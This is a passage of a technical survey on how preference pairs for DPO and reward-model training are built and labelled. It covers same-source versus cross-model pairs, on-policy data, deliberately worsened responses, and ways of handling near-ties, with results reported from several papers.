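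Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared the two kinds of pair directly. They took 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, collected new responses, and used DPO to train three fairly small models: LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B.

For the same-source pairs, they sampled five responses from one model and kept the two with the widest margin according to the ArmoRM reward model. The source was either the model being trained or a different one, such as Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B. For the cross-model pairs, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B, and ArmoRM chose the winner. (When training Gemma-2B, they used LLaMA-3-8B in place of Gemma-2-9B, because the two Gemma models are related.)

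Their hypothesis was that a good pair has a large difference in quality and few other differences. They combined the two into a distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, and the edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The term $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives the two responses. ArmoRM's margins are around 0.02, and for margins that small the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the margin. The metric is therefore close to a plain ratio of reward margin to text distance.

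The table gives averages for the datasets used to train LLaMA-2-7B, with reward margins in hundredths.

| Source of the pair | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B itself, widest of five | 427 | 32 | 2.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B, widest of five | 370 | 92 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B, widest of five | 526 | 159 | 2.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, one sample each | 542 | 226 | 2.03 |

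Using one source doesn't guarantee similar text. Two Mistral responses were almost as far apart in edits as a Mistral response and a Gemma one. The larger contrast is in the log-probabilities, where the cross-model pairs differed seven times as much as LLaMA-2's own. (That difference doesn't enter the DPO loss directly, because $h_\theta$ starts at zero for every response.)

Training raised LLaMA-2-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.6% to 22.4% with its own pairs, 15.9% with Gemma's, 15.5% with Mistral's and 14.1% with cross-model pairs. The order differed for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which did slightly better with cross-model pairs (20.0%) than with Mistral's (19.4%).

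Across the trained models, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. DCRM's correlation was weaker on two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard (0.49) and MT-Bench (0.20). A model's own pairs also tend to have a high DCRM, so these correlations may partly reflect the benefit of on-policy data.

### Giving cross-model pairs the same selection

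This comparison favors same-source pairs, because each consisted of the best and worst of five responses, while each cross-model pair was drawn without selection. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of five responses are on average about 2.06 times as far apart as two random responses. Dividing the same-source margins by 2.06 to remove the effect of selection gives roughly 0.8 for Gemma and 1.0 for Mistral. The cross-model margin was 2.03, at least twice as wide.

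Only part of that width comes from Gemma being the better model. Gemma's response scored 1.02 higher on average and won about 70% of the time. These figures imply an average margin of about 2.2 when Gemma won and 1.7 when Mistral won. If Gemma's lead were the same on every prompt, the normal model would predict an average margin of about 1.3, with Gemma winning around 80% of pairs. A few very low scores could explain the difference, but each model probably handles some prompts better than the other does. If so, two models with equal overall ratings could still produce fewer near-ties than either model sampled twice.

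Huang and Goyal later also chose cross-model pairs from a larger pool, picking the pair with the highest DCRM from five responses per model. The margin rose from 2.03 to 3.27, above the same-source margins for both Gemma and Mistral. For a fairer baseline in their appendix, they ignored text distance and picked the cross-model pair with the widest margin, which averaged 3.78.

The next table gives AlpacaEval win rates for all three trained models. Each cross-model pair has one response from Mistral-7B and one from a stronger outside model, which is Gemma-2-9B in the first two columns and LLaMA-3-8B in the third.

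| Training pairs | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Model's own, widest margin | 22.4% | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Stronger outside model, widest margin | 15.9% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Mistral-7B, widest margin | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Cross-model, one sample each | 14.1% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Cross-model, widest margin | 16.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
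| Cross-model, highest DCRM | 16.8% | 24.5% | 26.1% |

When same-model and cross-model pairs both have the widest margin available, the penalty for mixing sources largely disappears. The cross-model result is between the results for its two sources in two columns and slightly above both in the first. On Arena-Hard, cross-model pairs did better than both outside sources for the two LLaMA models but worse than both for Gemma-2B. Differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

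This baseline still isn't perfectly fair, as it now favours the cross-model pairs, which are chosen from ten responses instead of five. Even if the two models were identical, choosing from ten would widen the average gap by about a quarter. That is too little to explain a margin of 3.78 for cross-model pairs against 1.70 and 2.13 for single-model pairs. So the cross-model pairs were further apart in reward, but training on them was about as useful as using narrower pairs from one of the two models.

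About half of the total gain from choosing pairs by DCRM came from having more responses to choose from. The rest came from preferring pairs with less text distance. These pairs had somewhat smaller margins than the widest-margin pairs, but raised the win rate by 0.6, 2.8 and 1.7 points over them. Text distance doesn't work as the only criterion. When Huang and Goyal picked LLaMA-2's own pairs only for being close in wording and probability, its win rate was 14.8% instead of 22.4%, because near-copies have few useful differences.

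### Style as a shortcut

Differences in style are one possible reason why the wider margins didn't help. Suppose Gemma's response wins 70% of the pairs, and Gemma formats its answers in a recognisable way. A reward model could then predict 70% of the labels from the format alone. If it used no other feature, training would teach it to add $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ log-odds to any response in Gemma's format. This bonus wouldn't help a reward model that measured quality perfectly, but real ones measure it imperfectly, so a bonus for format can improve their predictions of the labels.

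Pairs from one model prevent this shortcut because both responses have the same source. A model trained on them can still learn a preference for length or confident phrasing if the judge has one.

Cui and colleagues tried to separate style from quality by including several sizes of model from the same series in their pool, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2's chat model, so that one style would appear in both good and bad responses. This is only a partial fix if some styles appear only in strong models' responses. GPT-4 is both in the pool and the judge, so any bias toward its own style would directly affect the labels. In Tulu 3, GPT-4o has the same two roles.

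The clearest example of a model learning style comes from a version of the experiment in which Gemma's response always counted as the winner, regardless of its ArmoRM score. Of the ten tokens whose frequency in LLaMA-2's answers increased most, five were emoji tokens and most of the others were formatting symbols.

This shows up much less when a judge labels each pair. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the winner and loser in 200 pairs from each dataset. The share of these differences that concerned quality and favoured the winner was 39.9% for cross-model pairs, 38.1% for Gemma's, 37.8% for Mistral's and 41.8% for LLaMA-2's own. The same test on LLaMA-2's answers before and after training gave between 28.7% and 29.8% for all four datasets.

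With only 200 pairs per source, these differences are too small to rank the sources. Listing three differences per pair could also miss many small stylistic ones. But if style had overwhelmed quality in the judged cross-model pairs, the first set of figures should have shown it, and cross-model pairs came second out of four there.

### Why the model's own text matters

Mixing sources made little difference to LLaMA-2-7B, but the choice of source mattered more. Its win rate was more than 6 points higher with its own pairs than with pairs from Gemma or Mistral, and nearly 3 points higher than the 19.6% it reached with pairs from LLaMA-3-8B, a newer model from the same family. The cross-model pairs with the widest reward margin had a larger margin than any of these but gave a win rate of only 16.2%, so reward margin alone can't explain the ranking.

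One explanation is that on-policy pairs concentrate on mistakes the trained model sometimes makes. If a flaw appears in 30% of its responses, 42% of random on-policy pairs will have the flaw in exactly one response, but no pair will differ in a flaw the model never produces. In pairs from other models, the differences reflect those models' weaknesses, and learning to avoid them may change little in what the trained model writes.

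Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the value of on-policy data more broadly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared offline training, which uses the responses in a fixed dataset, with online training, which keeps sampling new pairs from the current model. They used the same loss for both, a relative of DPO called IPO, and ran the comparison on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

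A method can look better simply because it changes the model more. The paper therefore compared results at equal distances from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained and starting models' output distributions. In both methods, win rates first rose with this distance and then fell as the model began to exploit errors in its training signal. Online training generally did better at a given distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

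The online method did better than the offline method even though it had no extra human labels and was also exposed to its preference model's mistakes on new pairs. That preference model was trained on the same fixed pairs that the offline method learned from directly, so any errors in those labels could affect both methods.

Tang and colleagues looked for other explanations for the gap, but neither the narrower range nor the lower quality of responses in the fixed datasets convincingly accounted for it. Offline training produced models that were better at telling which of two responses people preferred but wrote worse responses. Generating the fixed dataset from something close to the starting model did help, and Huang and Goyal's same-source pairs from the trained model are effectively this kind of data.

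Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) reached a similar recommendation in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by comparing training methods on toy problems and full-scale language models. They use the term "mode-seeking" both for methods that sample from the current model and for methods that actively push down the probability of bad responses. These methods concentrate the model's probability on some of the good responses instead of spreading it over everything that resembles the data.

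On-policy pairs, however, can't show a model how to avoid a mistake it always makes. A better outside model can supply the missing example. That may be why LLaMA-3.2-1B, the smallest model in Huang and Goyal's experiment, did better when trained on other models' pairs than on its own. Its win rate was 22.8% with its own pairs, 24.6% with Gemma-2-9B's and 27.8% with LLaMA-3-8B's, although its own pairs had more than twice the reward margin of either other set.

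The LLaMA-3-8B pairs were not especially unusual for the small model. Their log-probability difference under it was 61, about half that of its own pairs. But a stronger model from the same family isn't a reliable substitute for on-policy data, because Gemma-2B reached 27.0% with its own pairs and 25.1% with Gemma-2-9B's. The ordering reversed on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, where Gemma-2B scored better with Gemma-2-9B's pairs. InCo-DPO, described earlier, tries to get some of the benefits of both sources by having a stronger model write the first few tokens of each response.

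The online method in Tang and colleagues' experiment also suggests a way to divide the labeling. People can judge pairs from different models, where the gaps are wide, and a preference model trained on their answers can then label pairs from the model in training. The main weakness is that the preference model is trained on wide gaps but has to label much narrower ones.

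## What happens when one response is made worse on purpose?

Constructed pairs don't need a judge, but their results have varied widely. One 8-billion-parameter model learned as much from pairs that combined a small model's answer with an even smaller model's as it did from pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Similar labels left other models worse than before training. The most likely reason is that training on labels set by source rewards every consistent difference between the sources, including style.

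### Four constructions

The simplest method sends each prompt to a stronger and a weaker model and labels the stronger model's response as the winner. The label is wrong whenever the weaker model writes the better response.

A developer can also have the model answer once normally and once under an instruction to be vague or wrong, then store the bad answer without that instruction. *Just Say What You Want*, described earlier, uses this method. If the model ignores the instruction 10% of the time, those pairs contain two ordinary answers in random order, so about 5% of all labels are wrong.

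The developer inserts an error into a good answer by changing a number, deleting a step or reversing a comparison in a program. The label that marks the changed answer as worse is wrong if the change is harmless. For example, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" has no effect in a program that never compares equal values.

Minimal revision makes one response better instead. A stronger model fixes the faults in a weak answer and leaves the rest unchanged, and the original is labeled the worse response. This label is wrong if the stronger model introduces a worse fault than it removes.

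### How often is the stronger model's answer worse?

Huang and Goyal labelled Gemma-2-9B's response as better than Mistral-7B's in every pair, but their reward model, ArmoRM, scored Mistral-7B's response higher in about 30% of the pairs.

The error rate is probably lower than 30%, because ArmoRM makes mistakes too. If the label is right with probability $p$, ArmoRM is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If they agree 70% of the time and ArmoRM is right 85% of the time, about 21% of the labels are wrong.

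The table compares training on these labels with training on the reward model's labels for the same pairs. Gemma-2B's pairs each contain a response from LLaMA-3-8B and one from Mistral-7B instead. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other columns are win rates.

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, before training | 12.6% | 10.4% | 5.41 | 8.9% |
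| Reward-model labels | 14.1% | 11.5% | 5.52 | 10.6% |
| Stronger model always wins | 13.3% | 9.0% | 5.24 | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, before training | 14.2% | 15.3% | 4.66 | 10.9% |
| Reward-model labels | 20.0% | 21.6% | 5.01 | 13.6% |
| Stronger model always wins | 10.3% | 8.2% | 4.54 | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2B, before training | 16.1% | 10.3% | 4.80 | 5.4% |
| Reward-model labels | 22.4% | 15.0% | 4.96 | 7.7% |
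| Stronger model always wins | 16.8% | 16.2% | 4.53 | 6.2% |

With fixed labels, the two LLaMA models fell below their starting point on six of eight measures, all except LLaMA-2's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score and LLaMA-3.2's Arena-Hard score. Gemma-2B improved on three of four. Fixed labels did worse than the reward model's labels on 10 of the 12 measures. The paper's appendix gives LLaMA-3.2's AlpacaEval scores as 17.8% and 13.8%, and lists 10.3% and 8.2% under a different pair of models. If the appendix is right, LLaMA-3.2's length-adjusted score rose too.

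Wrong labels may explain only part of this. When Gemma wins 70% of pairs, the best bonus for Gemma's formatting is 0.85 log-odds, as calculated earlier. When Gemma wins every pair, formatting predicts the label perfectly, so a larger bonus always lowers the loss.

Huang and Goyal's analysis of differences between responses fits this account. In the training pairs, 36.3% of prominent differences concerned quality and favoured the winner with fixed labels, compared with 39.9% with the reward model's labels. The gap was much wider when they compared LLaMA-2's answers before and after training: the corresponding shares were 18.8% with fixed labels and 28.7% with the reward model's.

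Something similar happened in mathematics when Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B to prefer human solutions over its own on grade-school problems. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The trained model tended to repeat sentences containing nonsensical calculations, and it used more digits, as the human solutions did. Since the model initially solved about a quarter of such problems, many of the rejected solutions were probably correct.

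### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) got much better results with labels based on model size in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from the version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that precedes preference training, and kept Tulu 3's 271,000 prompts. A small model wrote every winner, and the next smaller model in its family wrote the loser. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

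| Training pairs | Winner's source | Loser's source | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's original pairs | Many models | Many models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched Tulu 3's original data, which cost about $10,000 to annotate with GPT-4o. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data.

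GPT-4o's judgments matched 80.5% of the labels on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. If those judgments are right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, about 6% of the labels were wrong, compared with 21% in the Gemma example.

Geng and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check that the direction of the gap mattered. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2 instead. Both changes are small but in the expected direction.

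It may seem odd that a model can learn from a winner no better than its own answers. Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the direction that classifies every input correctly, and let $\hat\theta_c$ and $\hat\theta_r$ be the directions that a stronger and a weaker teacher use, all of length 1. Training a student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers moves it, on average, along $\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r$. The useful part of that movement is

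$$\langle \hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r,\ \theta^*\rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r ,$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely each teacher points in the correct direction. The difference is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate, even if the student is better than both.

The labels can be quite noisy. If one teacher is right 70% of the time, the other is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the weaker teacher is right on about 39% of the inputs where they disagree. The student can still improve, because unrelated errors largely cancel over many examples.

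The teachers' errors don't cancel if the difference between the teachers lines up with a mistake the student already makes. Geng and colleagues show that this is unlikely when the classifier has many dimensions and the teachers' errors point in random directions. But the errors of real language models may not be random, and a consistent difference in style certainly isn't.

### Smaller models' failures

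In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the winning responses fixed and changed only the source of the losing ones. They first trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems. They then ran DPO on 24,248 new problems, pairing each winner, a GPT-4o solution that had passed its tests, with a loser that had failed at least one.

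The labels were therefore based on both the tests and the source, which removes most of the error that comes from ranking models. The table gives the share of sampled solutions to 5,000 other problems that passed. "Winners only" means further training on GPT-4o's solutions without the losing ones.

| Model trained | Winners only | Own failures, before first stage | Own failures, after first stage | Failures of 0.5B model | Best smaller Qwen source |
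|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 59.6% | 58.2% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 67.3% | 67.5% |

In all 18 combinations of a model and a smaller Qwen source, the smaller model's failures worked better than either kind of the model's own. Generating the smaller models' failures also took an estimated 1% to 50% of the computation needed to generate the model's own. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 14B model scored 83.2% with a 3B model's failures and 81.3% with its own.

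This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that on-policy pairs have an advantage. Here GPT-4o wrote every winner, so when the pairs used failures from the model being trained, that model's text was always the loser.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures are often near misses that share most of their code with a correct solution, and that the model already assigns them high probability, so DPO has less to contrast. To test this, they sampled eight failures per problem from each source and chose either likely or unlikely ones, based on the probabilities the 14B model assigned before DPO. The unlikely failures worked better for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. But extremely unlikely text isn't useful, as their gibberish experiments below show.

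### Small edits with a clear quality gap

Minimal revision can produce a clear quality gap with a few edits because all the edits are meant to favour the same response. Suppose a response has 20 sentences, each adding 0.4 log-odds to its quality if right and nothing if wrong, and a model gets half of them right. Two fresh responses will differ in correctness on about ten sentences, but those differences largely cancel, leaving an average gap of about 1.0 log-odds. If a reviser corrects four sentences in one response, the gap between the original and the revision is 1.6 log-odds, and four fifths of the text stays the same.

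D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), using 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the losing responses, and GPT-4-turbo revised them to be clearer, more correct and more engaging. In one example, Llama had counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three. GPT-4-turbo fixed the count but also added praise for Paris as a culinary capital, so a model can learn some unnecessary habits even from minimal revisions.

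They compared the revisions with two other datasets. In one, GPT-4-turbo judged two samples from Llama. In the other, GPT-4-turbo answered the prompt from scratch, and its answer was always preferred to Llama's.

They trained with DPO and with a variant called APO-zero. DPO only requires the difference between the winner's and loser's probabilities to grow, while APO-zero explicitly pushes the winner's up and the loser's down. The table gives the best change in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Edit distance is the average number of single-character changes between the two responses.

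| Pairs | Edit distance | DPO, June version | APO-zero, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two Llama samples, judged | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4-turbo over Llama | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The revisions beat GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers in every column, although the same two models supplied the text. Imitating the fresh answers improved the June score by 2.45 points, so the answers weren't the problem. DPO did worse because it also learned from irrelevant differences between GPT-4-turbo's answers and Llama's.

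The evidence that revisions beat judged on-policy pairs is weaker. Revisions clearly won only with APO-zero on the June version of MixEval-Hard, and with DPO they did worse on both versions. Part of their 7.65-point gain with APO-zero is probably luck, because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints scored on the same test. The average gain over those checkpoints was 2.93 points, still higher than for any other combination of pairs and training method. On AlpacaEval, the judged pairs gave the largest gain, 7.6 points against 5.1 for revisions, when each was used with its best training method.

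The revisions weren't very minimal either, since their edit distance was only 12% lower than the distance between two ordinary samples from Llama. Their main advantage may be that a larger share of the changes improved the answer.

### Why did the same kind of label help and hurt?

The size of the gap partly explains why Geng and colleagues' results conflict with Huang and Goyal's. If gaps are normally distributed, 80.5% agreement with the label implies an average gap of 0.86 standard deviations, and 70% agreement implies 0.52. Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance generally rose as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

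But gap size can't be the whole explanation. Gemma-2B improved on three measures even though its fixed-label pairs had a smaller average reward margin (0.0071) than those used for the LLaMA models (0.0102).

Drawing both responses from one model family may help by reducing differences in style. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their 3B-over-1.5B pairs, which changed about a fifth of the labels, and the trained model's average went from 63.4 to 62.9. For LLaMA-3.2, replacing fixed labels with ArmoRM's made a much larger difference. A judge corrects some wrong labels and also stops the source of a response from always predicting the winner. The second effect matters more when the two sources have different styles. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o's labels did change results on AlpacaEval 2, and the large difference for LLaMA-3.2 appeared on a version of the same benchmark.

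The two sources don't have to belong to one family, though. Cai and colleagues paired GPT-4o responses with responses from Qwen and Llama models, and training with Llama's failures worked better than training with the model's own failures in all nine programming comparisons. The trained models had already learned to imitate GPT-4o before DPO, and program tests don't measure style, so stylistic differences could do less harm.

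A shared model family doesn't guarantee success either. Geng and colleagues' model became worse than before training when it learned to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32B or 14B version. The probabilities of both the winning and losing responses fell, and the researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers much better than its own. The same may have happened when LLaMA-2 learned to avoid Mistral's answers. However, preferring 32B responses over 14B ones didn't cause a drop, so a strong losing response isn't always harmful.

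The strength of the trained model doesn't explain the conflict on its own. In Cai and colleagues' programming experiment, adding the 0.5B model's failures raised scores over training on winners alone by 2.2, 1.6, 0.6 and 2.3 points as the trained model grew from 7B to 72B.

Uncontrolled differences between the sources are still the best-supported explanation. The strongest evidence comes from comparing revisions with fresh answers, because both datasets used the same two models and prompts.

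### Planted errors and their traces

Inserting an error into one response should also make an excellent pair, because the edit changes the quality and almost nothing else. But the edit can leave a trace that is easier for a reward model to learn than the reason the response is wrong. If a script creates every worse response by changing one number, the model can get every label right by detecting numbers that don't fit the surrounding text, without learning anything about omissions or bad reasoning.

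As with pairs from other models, a planted error may be one that the trained model rarely makes. Answers written badly on request have the same problem if they exaggerate faults that are rare in normal use.

Geng and colleagues show that a model can exaggerate a planted difference far beyond what appears in the training pairs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer responses with three bold headings over responses with two. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, the average rose only to 6.1. The three-versus-two pairs taught the model that more headings were better but included no examples of too many.

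The most extreme way to worsen a response is to make it so bad that any judge could reject it at a glance. Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length, and the 14B model solved 60.92% of problems, compared with 60.89% when it trained only on the preferred responses. DPO had lowered the probability of the gibberish more than it lowered that of real failures, with almost no benefit.

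Real failures were more useful, but not only because of their specific errors. When Cai and colleagues moved them to different problems, the 14B model still scored 61.97%, against 62.63% when the failures matched the problems. Shuffling the code tokens in the moved failures gave 61.65%, although the result was no longer working code. Matching failures to problems didn't improve the 7B model's score, which was 58.53% with matched failures and 58.65% with moved ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from general features of the smaller models' code, and a higher score doesn't prove that a model has learned to recognise the errors in its training pairs.

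A developer who plants errors can check whether the trained model also ranks correct answers above answers with naturally occurring mistakes. Revising the model's own answers avoids unrealistic errors, but the revised answer, which is the preferred one, may carry traces of the reviser's style.

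## Should near-ties be labelled as ties, graded or discarded?

For DPO, discarding near-ties or training on them as ties has worked slightly better than forcing a winner, though the direct evidence comes mainly from one paper. The results for reward models conflict. One team found that dropping doubtful labels made its reward models less accurate, while others drop them routinely. Much of the conflict probably comes from the teams' different definitions of "doubtful". A label that is right 60% of the time is still worth having if it was cheap, unlike one that is right only half the time.

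### What a forced choice does

If a judge must pick a winner, a pair with an 11–11 split gets the same kind of label as a pair with a 22–0 split, even though the choice in the tied pair is arbitrary. DPO gives both labels the same weight at the start of training, because the model's margin is then zero for every pair.

Forcing annotators to choose may still be worthwhile. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct preferences for the response pairs in HelpSteer2, which already had separate ratings for each response. Three to five annotators judged each pair. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look harder at small differences rather than avoid choosing. This seems to have worked to some extent, since the combined annotations favoured one response in 45.5% of the pairs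 with equal helpfulness ratings.

Something other than quality may decide the close calls. Annotators found the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8%. For stronger preferences, the figures were 23.1% and 21.7%, so most of the second response's advantage came from slight preferences. This would be expected if the last response read leaves the stronger impression. But the separate ratings also favour the second response, so the second responses may have been a little better.

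### Models with three outcomes

If judges can call a tie, Bradley-Terry no longer fits, because it has only two outcomes. Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967. They assumed that a judge can't perceive very small differences and names a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, $\ln v$. For a quality gap $d$ in favour of $A$,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \ln v), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \ln v),$$

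and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $v = 1$ the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With $v = 3$ and two equally good responses, $\sigma(-\ln 3) = 1/(1+3)$, so each response wins a quarter of the time and half the verdicts are ties.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement: the odds of $A$ winning rather than losing should stay at $e^d$, however often judges call ties. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

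$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(A \text{ wins}).$$

At $\nu = 1$ the denominator is $(1+e^{-d/2})^2$, so $A$ wins with probability $\sigma(d/2)^2$. The model then gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley-Terry judges who each perceive half the gap, if their disagreements count as ties.

| Quality gap | Rao-Kupper, $v=3$: win / tie / loss | Davidson, $\nu=1$: win / tie / loss |
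|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

The two models predict the same share of ties when the responses are equally good, but Davidson's predicts many more ties when one response is clearly better. The right value of $v$ depends on how readily the judges call ties. If they called a tie on only 35% of equally good pairs, $v$ would be about 2.1 in the Rao-Kupper model.

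### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO. A pair labelled as a win still raises the margin, but a pair labelled as a tie now moves it towards zero from either side. They set $v = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, assuming that equal responses tie half the time, and didn't tune either value.

For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations made the clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made the tied pair. For TL;DR summaries, the tied pairs were the small-margin ones described earlier, about 15% of the data.

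The table gives each method's best result across the $\beta$ settings tried. Distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The summary win rate is against human-written summaries, with a reward model as judge.

| Method and data | Chinese–English BLEURT | Distance | Summary win rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
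| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

(The table leaves out one DPO run that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times too long, and where several runs share the best score it gives the one closest to the starting model.)

Forcing a winner on the tied pairs lowered scores by half a BLEURT point in translation and two percentage points in summarisation. Treating them as ties removed the drop in translation. Both tie-aware methods also matched the best ordinary DPO score while moving less than half as far from the starting model. That could matter in practice, because models that move further from their starting point are more likely to exploit errors in their training signal. On a smaller French–English task, the best scores were all between 76.4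 and 76.6.

The summarisation results rest on 256 posts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the two-point loss could easily be chance. In a more convincing check, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied TL;DR pair and trained with ordinary DPO again. The win rate was 60.9% with the reversed labels and 58.6% with the original ones. If the original labels had carried much information, reversing them should have lowered the win rate.

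However, leaving near-ties out of training can make the model overconfident about them. On unseen translation pairs with almost equal scores, the model trained only on clear pairs gave margins with a standard deviation of 13.2 at $\beta = 0.1$. A margin of that size corresponds to odds of more than 400,000 to one, when the odds should be close to even. Adding tied pairs with forced labels cut the standard deviation to 4.8, and the Rao-Kupper version cut it to 1.3. Training on tied pairs therefore reduced overconfidence even when their labels were effectively random.

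The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the ties, because the Rao-Kupper loss also requires a larger margin on clear pairs and the results include no run with that loss on clear pairs alone. The translation results are further limited because the same metric was used to pick the ties and score the results. Like the experiment, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which fits a reward model with a tie outcome, lacked human-labelled ties, and it names this as its limitation. Such labels do exist, since MultiPref's annotators and Chatbot Arena's users could both call a tie. But they would be messier to use, because Arena draws seem to depend mostly on the query, so a human "tie" doesn't always mean a gap of zero.

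### Asking how much better

Meta used the four-point ratings from Llama 2's annotators in the reward model's loss, by subtracting a margin $m$ that grew with the strength of the preference:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l) - m\big)$$

With $m = 3$, the model has to score the winner 3 points above the loser to reach the loss that the ordinary formula gives at equal scores. Meta tried two sets of margins across the four ratings, one running from 1 down to 0 and the other from 3 down to 0. The table gives accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs.

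| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was about half a point, and most of it came from pairs that were already easy. This isn't surprising, because near-ties get a margin of zero, which leaves the ordinary forced-choice loss. That loss doesn't push the two responses towards similar scores. The margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, which Meta flagged as a possible problem for reinforcement learning. Meta later dropped the margin term. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefits diminished as the amount of data grew.

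Wang and colleagues compared the margin loss with a simpler use of the same kind of rating, multiplying each pair's ordinary loss by a preference score from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The table gives reward-model scores on RewardBench, then win rates for a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO version of each loss.

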